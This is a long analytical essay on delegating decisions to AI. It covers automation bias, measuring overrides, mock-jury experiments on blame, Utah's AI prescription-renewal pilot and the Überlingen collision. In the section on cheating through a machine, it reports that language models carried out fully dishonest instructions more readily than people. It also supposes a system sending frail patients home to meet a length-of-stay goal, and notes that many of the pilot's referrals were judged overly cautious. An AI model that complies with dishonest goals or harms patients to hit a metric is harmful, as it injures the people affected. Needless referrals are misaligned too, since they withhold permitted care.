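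The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. This gives a hospital another reason not to require a page of justification for overriding the AI when agreeing with it takes a single click.

A delegator might also hope that people will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied how much people check without such pressure. *Automation*, her report for NASA, describes 80 students who had to respond to 100 events in a simulated flying task. Half had an automated aid that failed to mention six events and gave wrong instructions about six others. The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. But on average they missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid had not mentioned,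 while students without an aid missed 0.2. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain what they did. Telling doctors that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to make them look for the mistakes.

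Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested accountability directly in *Accountability and automation bias*, using a similar task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Making them accountable for something else, such as how quickly they responded, did not reduce errors. So a hospital that holds doctors accountable for how many reports they clear should not expect them to find more of the system's errors.

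These were students doing an unfamiliar task. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in a simulator, imposing accountability made no significant difference, perhaps because professionals have little to gain from a reminder that their work matters. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment with 52 students, in which a less reliable aid led to more errors in a simulated combat task, except among the students whom the researchers held accountable.

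Public pressure seems to affect how judges use algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon went back to normal, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves, since voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one who stayed in jail unnecessarily.

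A recommendation can also offer protection in the other direction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without explicit recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the consequences judges face for certain decisions. If so, a judge who follows the system may be seeking protection from blame as much as information.

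A hospital that disciplines staff only for bad overrides gives them a reason never to overrule the system, even when doing so could save someone. It should investigate cases where staff accepted wrong answers just as seriously. But rejecting correct advice also needs attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system more often than they accepted wrong advice.

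### How a hospital can measure its own overrides

A hospital needs evidence about its own staff, and the first step is to record the doctor's answer before showing the system's. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a doctor who agreed with the system from one who deferred to it. The hospital should also record the system's answer, the final decision, any fact the doctor gave as a reason, and what later turned out to be true.

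*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that anyone who measures how often people catch AI errors must also measure how often they leave correct answers alone. The share of overrides that were right is not enough. Suppose the system gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. One doctor overrules it 10 times and is right nine times, while another overrules it 90 times and is right 50 times. The second doctor raises the number of correct answers to 910 and the first to 908, even though the first was right in 90% of overrides and the second in only 56%.

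It is harder to find out who was right, because a hospital often sees the outcome only for the option it took. Suppose a system recommends biopsies for 100 patients and their doctors overrule it. Without samples, no laboratory finds the cancers the doctors missed, so the doctors may seem to have been right every time. If doctors instead order biopsies against the system's advice, each mistake soon shows up as a normal result. The records would then make doctors who order too few tests look better than more careful ones.

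Bail decisions have the same problem, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues got around it because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases gave a good idea of how similar defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extrapolated from how outcomes varied with the judges' leniency. A large hospital group could try this if patients see whichever doctor is on shift, but a single department would rarely have enough cases.

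A simpler method for diagnoses is to follow up every patient on whom the doctor and the system disagreed, regardless of whose judgment was followed. The Swedish screening trial did something like this for all its participants by counting cancers that appeared between screenings. A hospital could offer a repeat scan after three months, or ask a specialist to review the case without knowing who had recommended what.

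Follow-up is not enough to show whether overruling a treatment recommendation helped. If a nurse withholds fluids that the system recommended and the patient recovers, nobody can observe what the fluids would have done to that patient. The hospital would need a trial. Where both recommendations are accepted practice and patients consent, it could randomly assign which one is followed. It could also randomise the rule itself, letting staff on some wards overrule the system freely while requiring a second opinion on others. That would reveal effects that do not appear in override logs, such as nurses examining patients less closely because they no longer have the last word.

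The last obstacle is sample size. Suppose a doctor is right in 24 of 40 overrides, or 60%. A doctor who is right only half the time on average would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so among 60 such doctors, about eight would look skilled by luck. It would take roughly 200 overrides per doctor to have a good chance of telling apart one who is right 60% of the time and one who is right half the time, and many doctors would need years to make that many.

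The hospital can learn faster by grouping overrides by the reason given instead of by doctor. If staff cited dialysis in 40 overrides and were right in 30, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand tries. The delegator could then stop the system from triggering orders for dialysis patients, which would also protect those whose nurse did not notice the catheter.

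## Whom people blame when delegated decisions go wrong

Even if a hospital has measured its overrides, juries, patients and voters may judge its staff by other standards. Millar and Kerr predicted that overruling a better machine would be hard to defend, but that the public might still forgive a human's mistake more readily than a robot's. Researchers have since tested similar ideas by describing a decision that went wrong and asking people whom they blame.

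Outcome bias can distort the results of these experiments. If the patient lived when the doctor followed the AI but died when the doctor overruled it, people would prefer the first doctor for reasons that have little to do with the AI. Most researchers therefore give every version of the story the same bad ending, which makes the versions comparable but doesn't show how much of the blame comes from the ending itself. To measure that, researchers need to have some participants read a version that ends well, or judge the decision before they know the result.

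### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system with regulatory approval recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

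When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted its advice scored 5.77 on average and those who rejected it scored 3.87, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations. When it recommended the larger dose, the averages were 5.09 and 4.55, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations.

The first gap exaggerates the effect of the AI, because the doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unorthodox treatment. It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. Those who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 with that support and 4.55 without it, and those who gave the larger dose scored 5.09 and 3.87. The AI's support therefore raised scores by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised them by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored lower than one who gave five times as much on the AI's advice.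 Some legal scholars had expected the opposite, since malpractice law favours standard care.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report repeating the experiment in 2023 with a new American sample. They also ran it in Germany, where courts rely on medical experts they appoint themselves, with German physicians standing in for those experts.

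| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI in favour | Standard dose, AI against | Non-standard dose, AI in favour | Non-standard dose, AI against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the second American sample, the AI's support still raised ratings by the same amount at either dose, but only by 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. It made almost no difference to how German adults judged the non-standard dose. German physicians were clearly influenced by the AI's support only when the dose was non-standard, and they saw a doctor who wanted to give that dose as much more reasonable if the AI had suggested it.

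These results support Millar and Kerr's first prediction, but Millar and Kerr had in mind a machine with a better record than the doctor's, and regulatory approval doesn't show that the AI has one. Giving every version the same bad ending also only partly controls for outcome bias. Because the treatment always fails, people who read that the doctor accepted the AI's advice learn that the advice was bad, while people who read that the doctor rejected it will probably infer that it was good. The doctor who rejected the advice therefore looks worse partly because of something nobody could have known beforehand. Adding a version in which an expert testifies that neither dose would have helped could separate this bias from the effect of rejecting the advice.

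### Radiologists who contradict the AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was slightly lower, at half, when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and much higher, at nearly three-quarters, when the system had found it.

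Bernstein's group also told some participants the system's false omission rate, which is how often it is wrong when it reports nothing abnormal. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told the error rate think "AI is magic". A hospital that has measured its system's errors could use the figures in court, if the judge admits them.

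In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, all 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's answer in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. Outcome bias can't explain the difference, because in both versions the AI was right and the patient suffered the same harm.

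According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows yet whether reading the scan twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something. A hospital that records each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, in order to measure overrides, may also be protecting its staff from lawsuits. Jurors probably treat the first reading as a sign that the radiologist looked carefully, but it is weak evidence of care if she glanced at the scan for five seconds and typed "no bleed". The extra reading also did not help the patient in the story.

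### People who hand the task to a machine

The doctors in these stories work with a system that someone else chose, whereas Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, studied people who delegate. People hesitated to give a machine a task that affected somebody else, and impartial observers were rather critical of those who did. Gogoll and Uhl suggested that people may simply dislike the use of machines in moral matters, since neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the results. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* mentions another experiment from 2018, in which people found moral decisions less acceptable when a machine made them, even if the decisions turned out well. Both findings fit Millar and Kerr's second prediction.

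Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, got a different result when real money was at stake. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. Half were offered another person as the delegate, and the rest an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The other participant got a bonus if the answer to one randomly chosen puzzle was correct.

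Participants could raise or cut the pay of the person who had decided for them by up to €4. They set an amount for every combination of choice and result before they knew which had happened. On average, they raised the person's pay even after a failure.

| What the other person did | Average payment after success | Average payment after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Used own work, could have delegated to a person | €2.03 | €0.73 |
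| Delegated to a person | €2.09 | €0.83 |
| Used own work, could have delegated to an algorithm | €2.38 | €0.85 |
| Delegated to an algorithm | €2.70 | €1.30 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received about 45 cents more than people who had relied on their own work, a difference unlikely to be chance. People who had delegated to a person received only about 10 cents more, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help delegators escape punishment. But they did not test whether the 45-cent gap was larger than the 10-cent gap, and their published figures imply that chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two gaps about one time in five. Delegating to the algorithm also brought slightly more money after a success, so participants may have mildly approved of it whatever the outcome.

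Because this experiment varied the result, it also measures outcome bias. A failure cost the decision-maker between €1.27 and €1.53, about three times what delegating to the algorithm saved. Some of that loss may be fair, since a wrong answer is a sign of poor work. But each answer sheet contained both right and wrong answers, with about four wrong on average, and one randomly drawn puzzle determined which kind counted.

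Participants didn't seem to expect the algorithm to protect them from blame. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, but this difference too could have been due to chance. Participants who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate. They didn't show the reluctance that Gogoll and Uhl had found, perhaps because Feier and colleagues showed everyone the delegate's error record, or because they chose a visual task at which people could imagine a machine failing.

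### Public officials

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether taking advice gives a judge the same protection from blame. In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. The judge either decided alone, or followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In two samples totaling 2,765 Americans, participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for rejecting its advice than for deciding alone. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. All the effects were small, and in a third sample of 1,423 people they were even smaller and could have been due to chance.

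Participants blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less. Many thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and one explained that judges "hold the office". This suggests that managers may still be blamed for a tragic choice they delegate to a machine, though Danaher hopes a machine could relieve them of that blame.

Millar and Kerr's first prediction held up better among some participants than others. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. A jury's trust in experts might therefore affect whether it treats an override harshly or admires it.

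Other experiments on advice add to the disagreement. *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* found that people held a biased decision-maker less responsible when an AI was involved, and that a human adviser's involvement had about the same effect. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) reports that people saw selfish decision-makers as more responsible if they had followed an AI instead of a human, but did not punish them more. Punishment did depend on the content of the advice, and people who behaved selfishly after an adviser had urged them to consider others were punished more than those who had received no advice.

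Ignoring good advice seems to increase blame in most of these experiments, though much more for doctors than for judges. The evidence that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors is weaker. Observers in 2018 disliked delegation to machines, but Feier's participants were, if anything, more lenient when the machine failed. None of these experiments compared a patient harmed by a superior but imperfect machine with one harmed by a less reliable doctor, which is the comparison that Millar and Kerr's delegator would face.

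### When expected blame changes the decision

People who expect blame may choose the adviser who protects them from it instead of the one who performs best. This can be called defensive delegation, by analogy with defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to avoid lawsuits.

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI system about 100 patients and is right about 55 of them. Each mistake does the same harm, and every harmed patient sues. Using round figures from Bernstein's first experiment, assume she loses 75% of the lawsuits in which she wrongly overruled the system and 50% of those in which she wrongly followed it. If she always overrules it, 45 patients are harmed and she loses about 34 lawsuits. If she always follows it, 55 patients are harmed and she loses about 28. Following the system therefore reduces her losses in court but harms ten more patients. Overruling it would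 lose her fewer lawsuits only if she were right in more than 60% of the disagreements.

A medical director may face the opposite temptation. If people blame doctors for their own errors but blame the director for the system's errors, she can avoid all blame by leaving diagnosis to the doctors. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, her patients would receive 200 more wrong diagnoses as a result.

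One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" But a worry expressed in an interview may not affect how a doctor treats patients.

The best evidence that concern about blame affects real decisions comes from Albright's study of how recommendations made bail judges in Kentucky more lenient. The judges already saw a risk score for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation to be lenient if the score fell below a cut-off. The recommendation added no new prediction about the defendant, so better information can't explain the change. In a 2024 draft, Albright suggested that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover" if a released defendant committed a violent crime. That draft put the increase in lenient decisions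 at 50%, higher than later versions did.

Albright observed judges' decisions but not their fears. Some judges might also have followed a recommendation because it showed them what the court system now considered normal. The recommendations affected borderline cases, but the American Constitution Society reported in a 2018 brief that reforms built on such tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

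If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges behaved as though a recommendation would protect them from blame, but Ozer's participants did not blame their judge any less because of one. The judges may have been wrong about the public, or they may have been thinking of people other than the average voter, such as a senior judge, a reporter or an opponent at the next election.

### Cheating through a machine

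Delegators may also want to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people earn more by misreporting die rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules for a machine to report for them, and only about half were when they chose the machine's training data. When they only set the machine's goal, for instance by favouring profit over accuracy, more than 84% cheated.

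These people did not face a jury. The difference seems to arise because people who set a goal can leave the lie to the machine instead of spelling it out in a rule. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that the effects held whether delegation was voluntary or mandatory, so dishonest people's preference for delegation cannot explain them. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that language models were also more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

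Rolling a die for a small bonus is very different from running a hospital, but managers often set goals for systems too. An executive who tells a system to shorten the average hospital stay never has to tell it to send frail patients home too early. If it does so, the executive can sincerely claim that nobody ordered it. A forum should therefore ask what goal the delegator set and what the delegator could have expected the system to do to meet it.

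### From doctors to executives and ministers

The jury-style experiments are more useful to a hospital's lawyers than to its board, because in their stories the hospital already uses the system and the doctor has to decide about one patient. Tacconelli and colleagues note that their results do not address whether a hospital should adopt such a tool, which is the delegator's decision.

Participants also compared the doctor with other reasonable doctors. A health minister is harder to judge this way, because there are few other ministers to compare her with and voters disagree about what her goals should be. Her rule affects thousands of people at once, so the harm may appear as a pattern in the statistics, or as one terrible case that her opponents keep citing. People who read a short story for a survey don't hear such a campaign. The minister can also do things that the doctor in the story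 cannot, such as publishing her reasons beforehand or withdrawing the system after the first death.

Ozer's judge is closer to a minister because he holds public office, but he too decides about one defendant under a system that someone else introduced. Research on policymakers themselves is at an earlier stage. Wenzelburger's *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy* examines the question through a case study of American criminal justice policy.

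Even for doctors, the stories leave out much of a real trial, where jurors would hear experts from both sides explain whether following the AI was sensible. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but Tobia and colleagues point out that jurors' instincts still matter because settlements depend on what the lawyers think a jury would do.

### Whom people should blame

These experiments can show when people's judgements depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as which puzzle the computer happened to draw, but they can't show who deserves blame.

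The extra blame for Bernstein's radiologist is partly fair, because an AI warning gives her a reason to look again that a colleague without AI doesn't have. The strength of that reason depends on how often the system's warnings are correct. Suppose it flags 100 scans and only 20 contain a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is then usually right, and one mistake doesn't show that she was careless. If 95 of the flagged scans contain a bleed, she needs a much better explanation for dismissing one. Jurors who know only that the AI was right this time can't tell which situation she was in, so they should hear about the system's false alarms as well as its misses.

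Participants should also be able to consider other people's responsibility. Bernstein's mock jurors had one defendant, so they could not say whether the hospital had given her too many scans to read or whether the maker had hidden the system's weaknesses. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis said that users remain responsible when a machine carries out their wishes, that developers are responsible for missing safeguards, and that interface design matters too. Ozer's participants were willing to blame more than one party, since the blame they gave the algorithm did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

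Their extra blame for the judge who followed the algorithm is harder to defend. If the algorithm predicted better than judges do, and this judge had checked that the defendant's case was not unusual, following it was a reasonable way to decide. A judge who never read the case file would deserve the criticism regardless of what the defendant did afterward.

### A study of real delegators

To find out whether fear of blame distorts the choice of who decides, researchers would have to study people who make that choice. A national health service could ask medical directors whether doctors or an AI system should have final authority, and give each director evidence from cases in their own department where the two disagreed. It would tell half the directors, chosen at random, that inspectors will review their choice within a month, using only the evidence available when they made it. It would tell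 the rest that inspectors will review their choice only if a patient is seriously harmed. If the second group more often rejected the option the evidence favoured, the cause would be the blame they expected. With about 100 directors in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one group and 40% of the other chose the favoured option.

A second stage would measure the blame itself. Where the evidence did not clearly favour either rule, the health service could assign one at random, then record every complaint, lawsuit, disciplinary case and news report that followed a serious harm, and who was named in each. Detecting a gap as large as Bernstein's (50% versus 75%) would require about 60 harmed patients under each rule, while detecting a gap of ten percentage points would require nearly 400. To measure outcome bias, reviewers who did not know how the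 patients fared would judge a sample of the same decisions, including some that ended well and would never reach a court.

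## What institutions said when they were called to account

Some institutions have already had to explain why they let a machine or a human make the final decision. Utah state officials have been doing so since January 2026 for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Two older cases, a mid-air collision in 2002 and an Australian benefits scheme, involved much simpler automation. In both, official inquiries went through the records and worked out who had decided what. The public has little more than press reports and company statements about a strike that hit a school in Iran in 2026.

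### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In Utah, the state delegated some prescription renewals to AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose system renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. When the state announced the pilot on 6 January in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it said faster renewals would reduce missed doses and hospital visits, and promised to publish its findings.

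The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes each step of a renewal. Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew anything outside a list of about 190 medicines, which excludes controlled substances.

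Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The safety plan lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum scores. For a later pilot with another company, Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce did require more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

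To make this legal, the licensing division promised not to enforce the rule against practising without a licence. It also promised not to discipline a physician merely for being named on a renewal, as long as the physician relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, say that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards "are untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the second promise. Sparing a doctor who never saw the case may be fair, since that doctor would otherwise be in Elish's moral crumple zone, but it means the doctor's name on the prescription protects the patient less than it seems to.

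Patients kept their right to sue. Doctronic also said it had a malpractice policy covering the AI, which would hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026). But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance pays when the insured party is liable, so the company could argue from these terms that the policy had nothing to cover. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (Marketplace, 2026), Mello said courts had not yet settled whether the company behind such a system is responsible in the way a signing doctor is.

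Doctronic also cited its track record, saying that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, which both of the company's founders co-wrote. It refers to treatment plans; the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a prescription renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed since the last visit. The study was therefore weak evidence for the pilot by London's standard, under which a track record supports only the kind of decision tested. An article in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also called the pre-launch evidence limited and noted that nobody was planning an independent evaluation at the time.

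### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the licensing division, was the first body to demand an explanation. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, went to the board's March meeting to answer questions. Smith said there that he was afraid "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", as KUER reported in *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

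On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter to the state (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Boyd and the head of the licensing division answered the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

| The board's point | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live, and people with medical backgrounds must review such proposals first. | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions. The board can help to assess the data and future proposals. |
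| Each refill needs a clinician to reassess doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. | A physician approves every renewal in phase one. The system asks about the same matters and must pass complex cases to a doctor. |
| The state let "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients. | The state has no interest in any company's finances and wants only to find the best policy. |
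| The state should suspend the pilot immediately, pending discussion. | It will not, because physician review means the pilot is already operating safely at the standard of care. The AI office can change or cancel it at any time. |

The officials added in a footnote that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

They did not dispute that they had left the board out. They relied on other reviewers instead, but KUER noted that they did not disclose those reviewers' overall conclusions. The department told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board. But the board had complained that leaving it out put patients at risk, not that doing so was illegal.

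The reply about physician review was more convincing. A patient is probably about as safe when a doctor approves the renewal in advance as when the patient's own clinic works through a queue of refill requests. However, this justifies only phase one, and the pilot was designed to go further. The officials promised that the system would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the later phases, but they didn't specify what result would meet that standard.

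The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller defence in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on 6 May. It conceded that a patient's medical record may contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses that the prescription database lacks, and that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argued that ordinary care often doesn't use the record either. In most states a pharmacist can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, and clinics often approve refills with little individual review.

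This compares the system with the care patients actually get, as Millar and Kerr would want. The office admitted the comparison was imperfect, because a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It decided against requiring the record, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why if they refused both.

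The office also made concessions on specific drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly objected to some of those on the list. The memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed asking about signs of bleeding before every renewal and having current laboratory results on file. Yet the same memo defended the pilot on the grounds that its list excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The department had told KUER that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions", but only weeks after the letter the state was acting on several similar concerns.

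### What the first five months showed

In May the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with its recommendation 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

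The system referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Physicians thought the referral was right in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in 31%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would approve about 655 and question 65. The second would approve about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician approved.

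The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approvals and independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the recommendations. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary differences of opinion, but it doesn't show that the judgments they agreed on were correct.

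The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the system failed to ask about a new kidney problem and the patient didn't mention it, the reviewer might have no way of knowing. Adam Hart's patient would have been safe only if someone had told the system about her catheter. To find such omissions, a doctor would have to interview a sample of patients separately, without seeing what the system had collected, and someone would have to track what happened to patients after their renewals.

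The small number of renewals reviewed is another limit. Even if physicians checked 250 and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 renewals. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside security test had found some weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

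In June the American College of Physicians (2026) told the medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to work independently. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. The figures do suggest that the system was good enough to go on preparing renewals for doctors to approve. However, the 91% figure would not have met the 98% standard Utah set for Legion Health.

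Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since reviewers had often found it too cautious. The AI office was in no hurry for that change. If the company changes the settings, the 91% agreement rate will apply only to the earlier version, and reviewers will have to measure agreement again.

### What changed in Utah

In response to the questioning, the AI office started an independent review of Doctronic's data, set up a working group with the medical board, and removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. It now describes the board's criticism as a useful part of the arrangement. Companies in its pilots may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

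The office also made it harder to leave phase one. Under the old test, Doctronic could move on after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per medicine on the list. Now each group of medicines needs 250, and the office must approve the move. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. It described phase two as a review of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state and the company should publicly settle which figure applies before phase two begins.

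Meanwhile the programme grew. In September Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and review those for the next 500 daily, after they are issued. The state had also approved a third refill service, from August AI, and a pelvic floor therapy programme, but neither had begun by early October. Outside evaluators will now assess new proposals, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. On 9 October Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots. The Doctronic pilot's original term was due to end that month, and the office had to decide whether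 to extend it.

The FDA, which could call Doctronic to account, has been largely absent, although some experts think the company's system is a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide above Überlingen, in southern Germany. Skyguide, a Swiss air traffic control company, was responsible for that airspace. Its controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems, known as TCAS, told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew followed the controller, while the DHL crew followed TCAS. Both planes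 descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

The crews would probably have survived if both had followed the same adviser. If both had followed TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Russian plane would have descended while the DHL plane stayed level. Instead, the Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided.

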